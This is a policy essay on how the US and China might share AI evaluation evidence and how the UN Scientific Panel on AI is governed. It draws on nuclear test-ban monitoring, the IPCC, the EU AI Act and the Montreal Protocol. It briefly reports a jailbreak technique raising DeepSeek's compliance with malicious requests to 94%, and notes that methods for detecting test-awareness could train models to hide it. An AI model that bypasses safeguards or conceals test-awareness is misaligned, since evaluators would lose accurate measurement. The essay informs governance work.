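The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Of the stations, 170 measure tremors in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations meet common technical standards and sign their data digitally, which makes it hard for a host country to alter the data unnoticed. They send the data to a centre in Vienna, which gives every signatory both the raw data and its analysis. The treaty leaves each state, rather than the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and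 a state that distrusts the centre's analysis can do its own.

Scientists had tried out much of this before diplomats agreed on the treaty. From 1976, an international group of experts from both sides of the Cold War worked out how countries could exchange seismic data. The group ran three large trials, the last beginning in 1995.

The treaty has never come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Most of the network operates anyway, and it has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced.

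In February 2026, an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020. The head of the test-ban organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for the data to show what caused them. The data did not settle the dispute, but both governments could at least examine the same recordings.

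A state cannot stop seismic stations abroad from recording a large underground explosion, but AI evaluation has no equivalent instrument. Running an AI model gives off no signal that would reveal its capabilities to a distant observer. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its computing power, but a dangerous model and a harmless one can run on the same chips. Sending questions to a public model is a poor substitute because the developer can change the model, add a filter or close the account.

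AI evaluators also have more trouble than seismologists in interpreting what they measure. Seismologists can estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the tremor, with known margins of error. But two AI institutes can get very different scores for the same model just by prompting it differently, as Britain and the United States did in the first joint exercise.

Separating data from judgement would still be useful for AI, because it would let two governments accept the same test logs even if they disagreed about how dangerous the model is. Evaluators could also practise exchanging data before there is a treaty, as the experts of 1976 did. However, the test-ban treaty lets inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force. It has not come into force in 30 years, so even this unusually successful collaboration has not led to an inspection of a suspected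 test under the treaty.

### What can happen without an agreement

Models with downloadable weights come closest to giving both countries a common source of data. An American and a Chinese team can download the same model and compare cryptographic fingerprints of the files to confirm that their copies are identical. If they then run the same tasks with the same settings and publish full logs, anyone can check the results, and each government can draw its own conclusions.

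The United States and China already test each other's models, but they do so separately. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and manipulation. It found that none had crossed its red lines, although most had reached a lower warning level for persuasion and manipulation. In September 2025 CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models that it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When it used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the findings showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

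Chinese officials might reasonably read that announcement as trade promotion. But a Chinese laboratory doesn't have to trust Lutnick, because it can download the DeepSeek model, try the same technique and see whether it also gets about 94%. The 8% would be harder to check, since some of the American models in the comparison were closed.

This opportunity may shrink. Speakers at the Brookings discussion noticed Chinese companies moving toward a more mixed approach to openness, with staged releases, as commercial pressure grew. If the best Chinese models become closed too, each country will be able to test only the other's older or weaker models this way.

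Evaluators in the two countries can also exchange methods now. The network's guidance on automated testing is public, so CAICT could adopt it or publish criticisms of it, and American evaluators could do the same with Chinese benchmarks. The network's second joint exercise included Mandarin, so a Chinese university could rerun the Mandarin part and look for mistakes in the translations or marking. Singapore has run joint tests with American allies and hosted Chinese scientists, so it would be a natural place to compare the results.

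Incident reports need some coordination but not a treaty. California and New York have already coordinated on what counts as an AI incident. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the Chinese account mentioned above that his state could try cooperating with China first, because Washington may move slowly. An American state cannot conduct its own foreign policy, but it can publish its definitions and reports for Chinese researchers to use. The Brookings participants suggested two subjects narrow enough for the governments themselves to address: how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models and how to report the risks AI poses to the financial system.

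Closed models are much harder to evaluate across the divide. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also barred companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. A Chinese institute therefore lacks even authorised black-box access to some of the models it would most want to test. A host in Singapore could run Chinese tests on the public versions of the American models and American tests on closed Chinese models, then send the logs to both sides. This would require the developers' consent, and either government could forbid it.

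Inspecting the weights, training records or internal use of a closed model would require a political agreement. Neither government is likely to let the other's experts examine technology it considers a strategic asset. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". American evaluators can inspect some American models, and Chinese evaluators may get similar access in China, but for now each country would have to take the other's findings largely on trust.

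### Could shared tests help a rival?

Some people object that helping a rival test its models also helps it improve them. The worry is well founded for certain tests. Developers train agents by giving them tasks, scoring the results automatically and rewarding success, so a realistic set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring can also be used to train a model to hack better. Evaluators also learn how to get the best performance from a model, and a developer could use those techniques in its products or a military in its weapons. Even a list of questions about pathogens can reveal what government experts consider dangerous and feasible. The country with the stronger models has more to lose from sharing, so Washington takes this objection especially seriously.

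*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger of cooperation depends on what the rivals share. The paper considers how far each kind of cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable. This fits the experience of the institutes' network, whose members learned a great deal from comparing output limits, translations and marking errors, information that a rival could do little harm with.

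The reply is convincing for ordinary methods, and Bessent's plan to exchange best practices suggests that at least part of the Trump administration agrees. But the reply does not justify giving a rival realistic cyberattack exercises, biological question sets or the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities. The two countries could still compare harmless imitations of those tests, as institutes that trust each other might.

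Refusing all exchange is also risky. If a faulty test misses a dangerous ability in a Chinese model and the developer then releases the model's weights, Americans will face the consequences too, and the same is true in reverse. An American who spots a flaw in a Chinese laboratory's scoring program therefore has a selfish reason to report it.

Some methods are harder to classify. A technique for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested would help evaluators in both countries, but a developer could also use it to train a model to hide the signs. Evaluators would have to decide such cases one at a time, with advice from people who know what the other side can already do.

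## How should an international scientific panel be chosen and protected?

An international panel could give American and Chinese officials the same account of the published evidence, even while neither country lets the other examine its closed models. This helps only if governments accept the panel as fair and scientists trust its methods. In a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke explains why it is hard to achieve both. Governments are more likely to act on findings that reflect their priorities, and they may ignore even a sound report if scientists shut them out entirely, but the findings lose credibility if governments get too involved.

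Governments have a large role in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a much smaller one in the *International AI Safety Report*, and almost none in the UN Panel's work once its members are appointed.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments elect the leaders, who select the authors from nominees | Britain chose the chair; governments named an advisory panel | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people; the General Assembly appoints them |
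| Who pays | Governments, through voluntary contributions | Britain, as host | The UN, from existing resources, and voluntary donors |
| Who sets the questions | Governments and scientists together | The commissioning governments set the scope | The General Assembly set the scope; the Panel picks topics |
| Who reviews drafts | Outside experts and governments | The advisory panel and senior advisers | Mainly the Panel's own members, for the first report |
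| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair | The Panel, by "broad consensus" |
| How long a report takes | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, but about three months for the first |

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IPCC works. Scientists work in groups on the physical climate, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. They write a long technical report based on peer-reviewed research. Representatives of 195 governments then have to agree on every line of a shorter summary for policymakers.

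Governments that approve a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later, and officials can use it directly in national policy and international agreements. A reader who suspects that diplomats weakened a sentence can compare it with the scientists' chapter it is based on. But approval also lets governments bargain over how to describe the evidence. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

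The bigger obstacle for AI is the IPCC's slow schedule. If governments had commissioned a report on this schedule when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would be due between November 2028 and November 2029. The long cycle does leave time for extensive review of drafts, which is one reason the IPCC's reports stand up to scrutiny.

IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, has a lighter procedure that takes about three years, which would still be too slow for AI, where the best models change every few months. Governments help decide what each assessment covers and check the summary in less detail. Authors may use government reports and indigenous knowledge as well as peer-reviewed papers. Pouget and colleagues report that this flexibility made the work less consistent and less relevant to policy, and that a 2019 review urged IPBES to do more to influence policy.

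### Editorial control for one chair

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the first *International AI Safety Report*, but Britain alone decided how to produce it and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. An advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts, as did senior advisers from universities, companies, civil society and government.

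Members of the advisory panel could publish a dissent but couldn't block the text. Ireland's representative published one in the interim edition, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". Readers learn more this way than from an IPCC summary, because negotiators can settle an objection to a summary by changing a sentence, and readers never find out who objected.

The process was also fast. Bengio's team published the interim edition in May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit. The first full edition followed in early 2025, an update on capabilities later that year, and a second full edition in February 2026.

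Pouget and colleagues identify several limits in the original process. The report covered only advanced general-purpose AI and only its risks, although many governments care at least as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, and most were rich. Its writers used published sources and could not include classified or company data, so the report could not close the information gap between developers and everyone else.

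Giving one person the final word has another drawback. Bengio is a distinguished scientist, but he is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and has warned publicly about catastrophic risks. A government that thinks he overstates those risks can register a dissent, but it can't appeal to anyone else to change the text.

The report also depends on governments' continued interest. More than 30 countries and international organisations named members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. Pouget and colleagues wanted the report to have a permanent home, a lasting mandate and long-term resources. The report does not appear to have gained these, so there will be another edition only if Britain or another host chooses to continue.

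### Why governments have no formal place in the UN Panel

UN negotiators spent much of 2025 arguing about how much control governments should have over the panel. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised early consultations, suggested open nominations under a selection committee. In March, Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, published a draft with two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a notice from a civil society project, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts and the General Assembly elected a 40-member advisory committee.

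Groups outside government commented on both committees. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended letting an advisory council review the experts' annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), a letter from civil society groups, called for strong safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance". It also asked that members of both committees keep disclosing their interests after being appointed.

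The G77, the bloc of developing countries that Oweke negotiated for, wanted a panel more like the IPCC. Government representatives would have formed a plenary, and states would have elected the panel's leaders with fair representation for each region. Independent scientists would have staffed the working groups.

Developing countries had good reasons to want a plenary. AI research is concentrated in rich countries and China, so a panel chosen purely by scientific reputation could easily neglect everyone else's concerns. A plenary would have given developing countries a reliable way to raise their priorities, whoever was on the panel. In June, Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the G77 and China stressed the primacy of member states and wanted more support for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies. The organisation, which promotes human rights in digital policy, objected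 that this position left little room for anyone outside government.

Richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the scientists. They worried that an elected plenary could delay a report or press its authors to drop a finding that embarrassed a powerful member. The IPCC's experience shows that this worry is reasonable. Richer countries also had less to lose from keeping governments out, because their universities and companies already produce much of the evidence that a panel would cite.

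A May draft, described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, came close to a compromise. A "Plenary on AI" would have met twice a year and elected 10 of the 20 people who chose the panel's members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other 10. States would have had half the say over who joined, but no right to approve what the scientists wrote.

By June the draft no longer included the plenary, and the G77 and China said they could not support the draft. The August resolution did not restore the plenary, but it made smaller concessions. It promised balanced geographic representation, told the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and allowed up to two yearly discussions between the co-chairs and the General Assembly instead of one. The G77 then joined the consensus.

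The resolution also became stricter about conflicts of interest. The June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose them, while the final text from the UN General Assembly requires disclosure before appointment and throughout the term. It also requires donors' contributions to be public.

Developing countries therefore gained seats on the panel instead of a formal procedure. Eight of the 40 members are from African countries, whereas the international network of AI safety institutes has one African member. Having these scientists on the panel helps, but they don't represent their governments, and the next panel doesn't have to share their priorities.

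### Forty members and one vote

The UN invited applications from September 25 to October 31, 2025. The UN's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so fewer than one in 60 applicants got a place. The Secretary-General's list of 40 had 19 women and 21 men. Under the resolution, no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could be UN employees.

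The General Assembly voted on the whole list at once in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

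Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its members because it had serious reservations about the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Voting on the whole list protects scientists from hostile governments that might otherwise reject them one by one, but it also prevents a state from voting against only one person, even when it may have good reason to object.

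The limit of two members per country also has a gap, because it applies to members' nationalities and not to the countries where their employers are based. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, but the Panel lists only two members from the United States, so at least two of the four must be listed under other nationalities. The limit on shared affiliations stops one company from holding three seats, but it does not limit how many seats the whole industry can hold.

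Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel says each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise gives members a good reason to refuse when a minister or manager asks for a favour, but it can't stop an employer from punishing a member after the term ends for having criticised its products.

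The Panel may not study military questions, and it takes this to exclude the military misuse of chemical and biological technologies as well as autonomous weapons. It can therefore study whether AI helps a terrorist make a pathogen but not whether AI helps an army do so, although much of the scientific evidence would be the same.

### The first report, its staff and its money

The Panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs on March 3, 2026. It had to have something ready for the Global Dialogue on July 6. In about three months, the members, most of whom also had full-time jobs, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, or nearly five a week.

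The UN had announced that the Panel would present its first annual report in July. The Panel instead released a "preliminary" report, and the UN now expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. This change was sensible because the Panel had little time for outside review. The preliminary report describes discussions among the members and presents the result as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts. Its disclaimer states that members' agreement is "not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", an error that a careful outside reader would probably have corrected.

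Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, coordinates the secretariat from his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office this job and preferred to draw on AI expertise from across the UN. They also wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. The FAQ describes a broader role that includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel".

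The secretariat has some protections against interference. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. Three staff from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing, and they answer to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union. The published safeguard for the drafting staff does not mention the rapporteurs. Their employers have their own AI programmes and compete for mandates, so readers should be able to find out what the rapporteurs contributed.

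The General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to donate. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, established by the founder of eBay and his wife. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. A donor that stopped giving could therefore do real damage to the Panel's work.

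### What the critics want changed

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the Panel has not shown how it protects its independence. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured it, but they object that outsiders can't check. The Panel's report names the donors but not the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in kind rather than money. It also contains no declarations of members' interests.

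Both the critics and their publisher have connections to the Panel. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both facts, but the Panel's report does not make comparable disclosures about its own members.

Other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend full publication, along with a committee and rules on recusal. In its FAQ, the United Nations says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the Panel impartial, but it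 mentions neither published declarations nor recusal.

A committee is probably the most urgent of these. Readers can see from a published declaration that a member works for a technology company, but someone still has to decide whether that member may draft the chapter on the company's products. The Panel would lose useful experience if it excluded all four company employees, but very little if it only kept them out of decisions about their own employers.

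The absence of agreed procedures is a broader problem. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides the rules on reviewing drafts, resolving disagreements and managing conflicts of interest. At the UN Panel, Oweke explains, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules. Negotiators left this open because they could not agree on detailed principles. This lets the Panel adapt quickly, but its leaders could also change a procedure halfway through a difficult report without anyone outside knowing. On the day the members were appointed, Britain asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

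The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and dissent, but its report claims broad consensus and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues think this plays down real differences. The report does admit uncertainty, such as about AI's effects on jobs and whether the tools for governing it work, but a reader can't tell whether 39 members supported a sentence or 25. According to Inter Press Service, Ressa told reporters on July 1 that differences between the members had been evident but that they had found a shared language in the science. It would be useful to know what those differences were.

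Asked at the same briefing why the Panel makes no policy recommendations, Bengio said that they would make its work very politicised and "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence. This is a good reason to leave them out, but doing so doesn't remove politics from the choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues point out that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. The report also covers children's rights, languages, jobs and the environment, so the imbalance is a matter of degree. A short explanation of how the members chose and ranked their topics would let readers judge the selection.

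The critics also object that the Panel warns about developers testing their own models while relying on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is partly fair. Some of the Panel's figures come from METR and Epoch AI, which are not developers, but METR depends on developers for access and OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The Panel can't avoid such evidence, because little else exists on frontier models, but it could state beside each result who ran the test, who paid for it and whether a developer could restrict what the testers published.

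Two of the proposed reforms depend on the UN and its member states. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no one can link a donor to a particular output, and they want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat. Multi-year commitments to the pool would be better still, because a donor could not react to one report by withdrawing funding for the next. Compulsory contributions would offer more security, but the United States, which pays the largest share of the UN budget and opposes the Panel, would probably resist them.

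The proposal to publish full records of the members' deliberations is less convincing. A scientist who lives under an authoritarian government, or who works for a company under discussion, may speak less freely if the transcript is public. The Panel could publish the arguments and its reasons without naming who said what, and let members sign a dissent.

### The case for two separate reports

Pouget and colleagues foresaw many of these difficulties in August 2024, when the UN Panel was still a proposal. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on an expert workshop held that July. They argued that no single body could be fast, technically deep, open to every country and politically influential. Involving more countries slows the process, and covering more topics creates more opportunities for disagreement. Strict reliance on peer-reviewed research also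 excludes much of the latest evidence on AI.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report through a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists together covered AI's benefits and risks over several years. Independent scientists would publish a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its scope. The UN could formally request the scientists' report and use it as one of its sources.

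The paper considered three hosts for the narrow report. The network of AI safety institutes had the closest ties to the technology but included few countries. The OECD had long experience of producing annual technical reports, but its members are mostly rich countries and don't include China. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was less politically contentious but had less reliable funding.

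Half of this plan has happened. The *International AI Safety Report* has continued past its original one-year mandate as a yearly, scientist-led account of advanced AI. The UN also created a panel with a broad subject, but it publishes every year and its scientists have the final say, whereas Pouget and colleagues wanted a slow process with government approval.

In this respect the Panel is closer to UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, than to the IPCC. Governments give UNSCEAR data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids questions about the economic benefits of nuclear technology. The Panel has even less government involvement than UNSCEAR, and its field changes faster and has far more money at stake.

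The world therefore has two annual reports by independent scientists and none that governments have negotiated. The two overlap heavily on the dangers of advanced AI, and Bengio helps lead both. Pouget and colleagues recommended that they share some experts and staff, but warned that too close a connection would let problems in one affect the other. If Bengio seriously misjudged a risk, both reports could repeat the error. Choosing a different chair for the next *International AI Safety Report* would make this less likely, and the UN would still have his experience.

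The paper warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of AI's risks. That has not happened so far, and Tucker and colleagues instead complain that the Panel gives catastrophic risk too much attention. The paper also warned that such a process might lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. It is too early to judge whether the Panel does, although 117 votes in favour are a reasonable start.

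The original plan also had a weakness, which it partly acknowledged. It said that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, given how often intergovernmental bodies have become deadlocked. The negotiations of 2025 suggest this doubt was justified, since governments could not agree even on a plenary with no power over the text. If they had agreed on the full IPCC model, the panel's first report would probably still be years away.

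### Giving governments a say without a veto

The UN Panel could involve governments more without letting them approve its findings. It has already said that it will take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". That offer needs limits, because a state that can set tasks can also keep the Panel busy with harmless ones. A yearly report could follow this schedule:

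1. Governments, scientists and the public propose questions. The Panel publishes the proposals and explains which ones it chose.
2. Small groups of members write the chapters. Anyone with a financial or professional interest in a chapter's conclusions stays out of decisions about it.
3. Outside experts and all governments comment on the same draft during the same six weeks.
4. The Panel publishes the comments with its replies and prints any dissent that a member wants to sign.
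5. The Panel alone approves the final text.

This arrangement borrows public comment by governments and signed dissent from the *International AI Safety Report*, and formal review of drafts from the IPCC. Developing countries would gain a regular way to influence the questions. Richer countries would keep the protection they wanted most, which is that no diplomat could delete a finding. A government that wanted a sentence changed would have to explain why in public, which should discourage the weakest objections.

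The schedule would need more staff to sort and answer the comments. It would also favour governments with experts who can comment on a technical draft in six weeks, so the UN could help small delegations or let regional groups respond together. Thematic briefs on urgent subjects would need a shorter review, perhaps two weeks with a few outside experts, and should state clearly that they have had less scrutiny.

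Governments already have strong influence over the Panel because they can decide whether it continues. The General Assembly may consider the mandates of the Panel and the Global Dialogue in a review that starts after its 2027 session opens in September, a few months after the first comprehensive report. Members who want the Panel to survive may hesitate to publish something that offends many states just before that decision. A mandate covering two or three full reports would weaken this pressure, because governments would have to judge several reports rather than only the latest one.

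The Assembly could also stagger the members' terms, replacing about a third of the Panel each year. All 40 terms now end on February 11, 2029, and the resolution has no rule on reappointment. An entirely new panel would have to learn the work from the beginning, as this one did in the spring of 2026. With staggered terms, most members would always have written at least one report together, and no single Secretary-General would choose the entire Panel.

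## How can scientific findings change what governing bodies decide?

The UN Panel's members can publish any finding they agree on, but no government has to act on it or even reply. Scientists in some other fields have much more influence over decisions because a law or treaty specifies what must happen after they report.

### Five links between science and decisions

The table runs from the weakest link to the strongest.

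| Link | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish a report | *International AI Safety Report* | Nobody has to do anything |
| Scientists present a report to states | The UN Panel at the Global Dialogue | States hear the findings and may ignore them |
| A government has a duty to respond | Britain's Climate Change Committee | Ministers must answer in Parliament |
| An alert opens a formal procedure | The EU's scientific panel on AI | The European Commission may investigate the model |
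| A finding triggers a rule | Cancer classifications under California law | The state must list the substance |

The Climate Change Committee advises the British government under a 2008 law. It reports on progress every summer, and ministers must publish a response by mid-October. They can reject the advice but must do so in public. In May 2019 the committee recommended a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made it law about eight weeks later.

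A 1986 California law turns some scientific findings into regulation almost automatically. It requires state officials to list substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has identified as causes of cancer, whether or not they agree with IARC. Businesses must then warn people before exposing them to a listed substance. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in March 2015, and California listed it in July 2017.

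The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, falls between the last two rows. Its scientists report on a fixed schedule, and governments can then adopt tighter limits that bind every member.

### An alert in the European Union

The EU has the strongest AI-specific link between scientific findings and governing decisions. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission. The experts must be independent of AI developers, publicly declare their interests, and take instructions from no one. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places.

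Article 90 lets this panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" in two situations. The experts may suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Or they may suspect that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", in which case its developer has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. An alert can lead to action as follows:

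1. The panel sets out the facts and its reasons, and names a contact at the developer.
2. The Commission informs a board of member states' representatives and can then use its powers to look into the matter.
3. It can demand documents from the developer and, if these are not enough, use its Article 92 power to evaluate the model, with members of the panel if it wishes.
4. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

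The panel can begin once it has reason to suspect a risk, even without proof. This is sensible because outside scientists rarely have proof about a closed model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

The weakness is that the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Article 90 sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't require the Commission to explain why it did nothing. The Commission also wants Europe to attract AI investment and has to manage trade relations with the United States, where most of the affected developers are based, so it could leave an alert unanswered for reasons unrelated to the science.

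There seems to be no public report of any alert so far. The panel may still have sent one, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts. The procedure has also applied only since August 2026. A rule requiring the Commission to publish each alert and its reply, with security details removed, would combine the EU's power to investigate with a duty to respond like Britain's.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

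In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by half over about a decade. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Many governments suspected the cut would not be enough, so the treaty included a way to revise its limits.

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to review the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels prepare the evidence. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, a second the effects of its loss, and a third the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

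Governments can then change the limits through an "adjustment". A member proposes new limits at least six months before a meeting. If governments can't reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal with two-thirds of the votes, provided it also has majorities among both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member, including any that voted against them, without ratification by national parliaments. They normally take effect six months after formal notice.

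The procedure worked quickly. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000 in developed countries, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase down the climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs, but the US Senate did not approve the amendment until 2022.

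Much of this would be hard to repeat for AI. The treaty controls measurable quantities of known chemicals, and scientists can calculate how a given cut will affect the ozone layer, but nobody can calculate how much a stricter testing rule would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. Ozone scientists, like seismologists, can also take measurements without anyone's permission, which evaluators of closed models cannot do. In 2018, for example, ozone scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

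Above all, members of the Montreal Protocol had already agreed to a treaty under which other members could outvote them. AI has no comparable treaty whose rules could be adjusted in response to a panel's findings.

Two features of the treaty would transfer more easily to AI. It keeps the scientists who measure the damage separate from the experts who judge the alternatives, many of whom come from industry. An AI panel could keep developers' staff out of its judgements about danger and still ask them which safeguards are practical. The treaty also pays developing countries to comply, through a fund that governments set up in 1990. China and India joined within the next two years.

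### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Panel's main audience is the Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel had one hour out of nearly 15 to present its report, on the first morning, after the opening ceremony and before the ministers spoke. This was a good position, but the report had come out only days earlier, so many ministers had probably prepared their speeches without it.

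According to remarks published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres opened the session by saying that the Panel would provide the evidence and that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction". The research institute IISD listed his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

The sessions that followed covered four broad themes: AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, its safety, and human rights. They did not go through the Panel's findings, so a government could speak on every theme without saying whether it accepted any particular finding.

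Costa Rica made one of the more concrete proposals. According to a United Nations transcript, it asked countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual test methods before the 2027 Dialogue. It also wanted them to work towards recognising one another's tests. The institutes' network is already working on parts of this, so Costa Rica's plan could give countries outside the network a way to join in.

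The meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as closing divides between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. It does not list independent evaluation.

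One of the Panel's findings does closely match the summary. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel had reported that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence the technology's development as well as unequal access to it. The summary calls for moving beyond access towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI. But developing countries were making this argument before the Panel existed, so the match does not show that the Panel changed anyone's mind.

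The Dialogue reached governments that other meetings had missed. CADE reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), written three weeks after the meeting, puts attendance at 2,200 people from over 100 countries. According to allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If CADE's figure is right, that is about two-thirds of the countries that attended.

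NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a stronger result, in which the Dialogue would produce a roadmap with an annex setting out a common framework for testing frontier models. The UN Panel and regulators would have written the annex together, including thresholds for what developers must disclose. This would have given the Panel's work a direct route into policy, but it would also have made the Panel a co-author of rules, which is hard to reconcile with its mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

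The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed this mismatch. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, there will be no session to consider any report the Panel finishes in 2028.

The New York session could still produce more than the one in Geneva. The resolution that created the Dialogue requires its co-chairs to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. An agreed text would not be binding, but governments could not later deny having accepted what it says.

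### Why governments put capacity first

Consultations before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments put capacity-building first while most other groups put safety first, but do not explain the difference.

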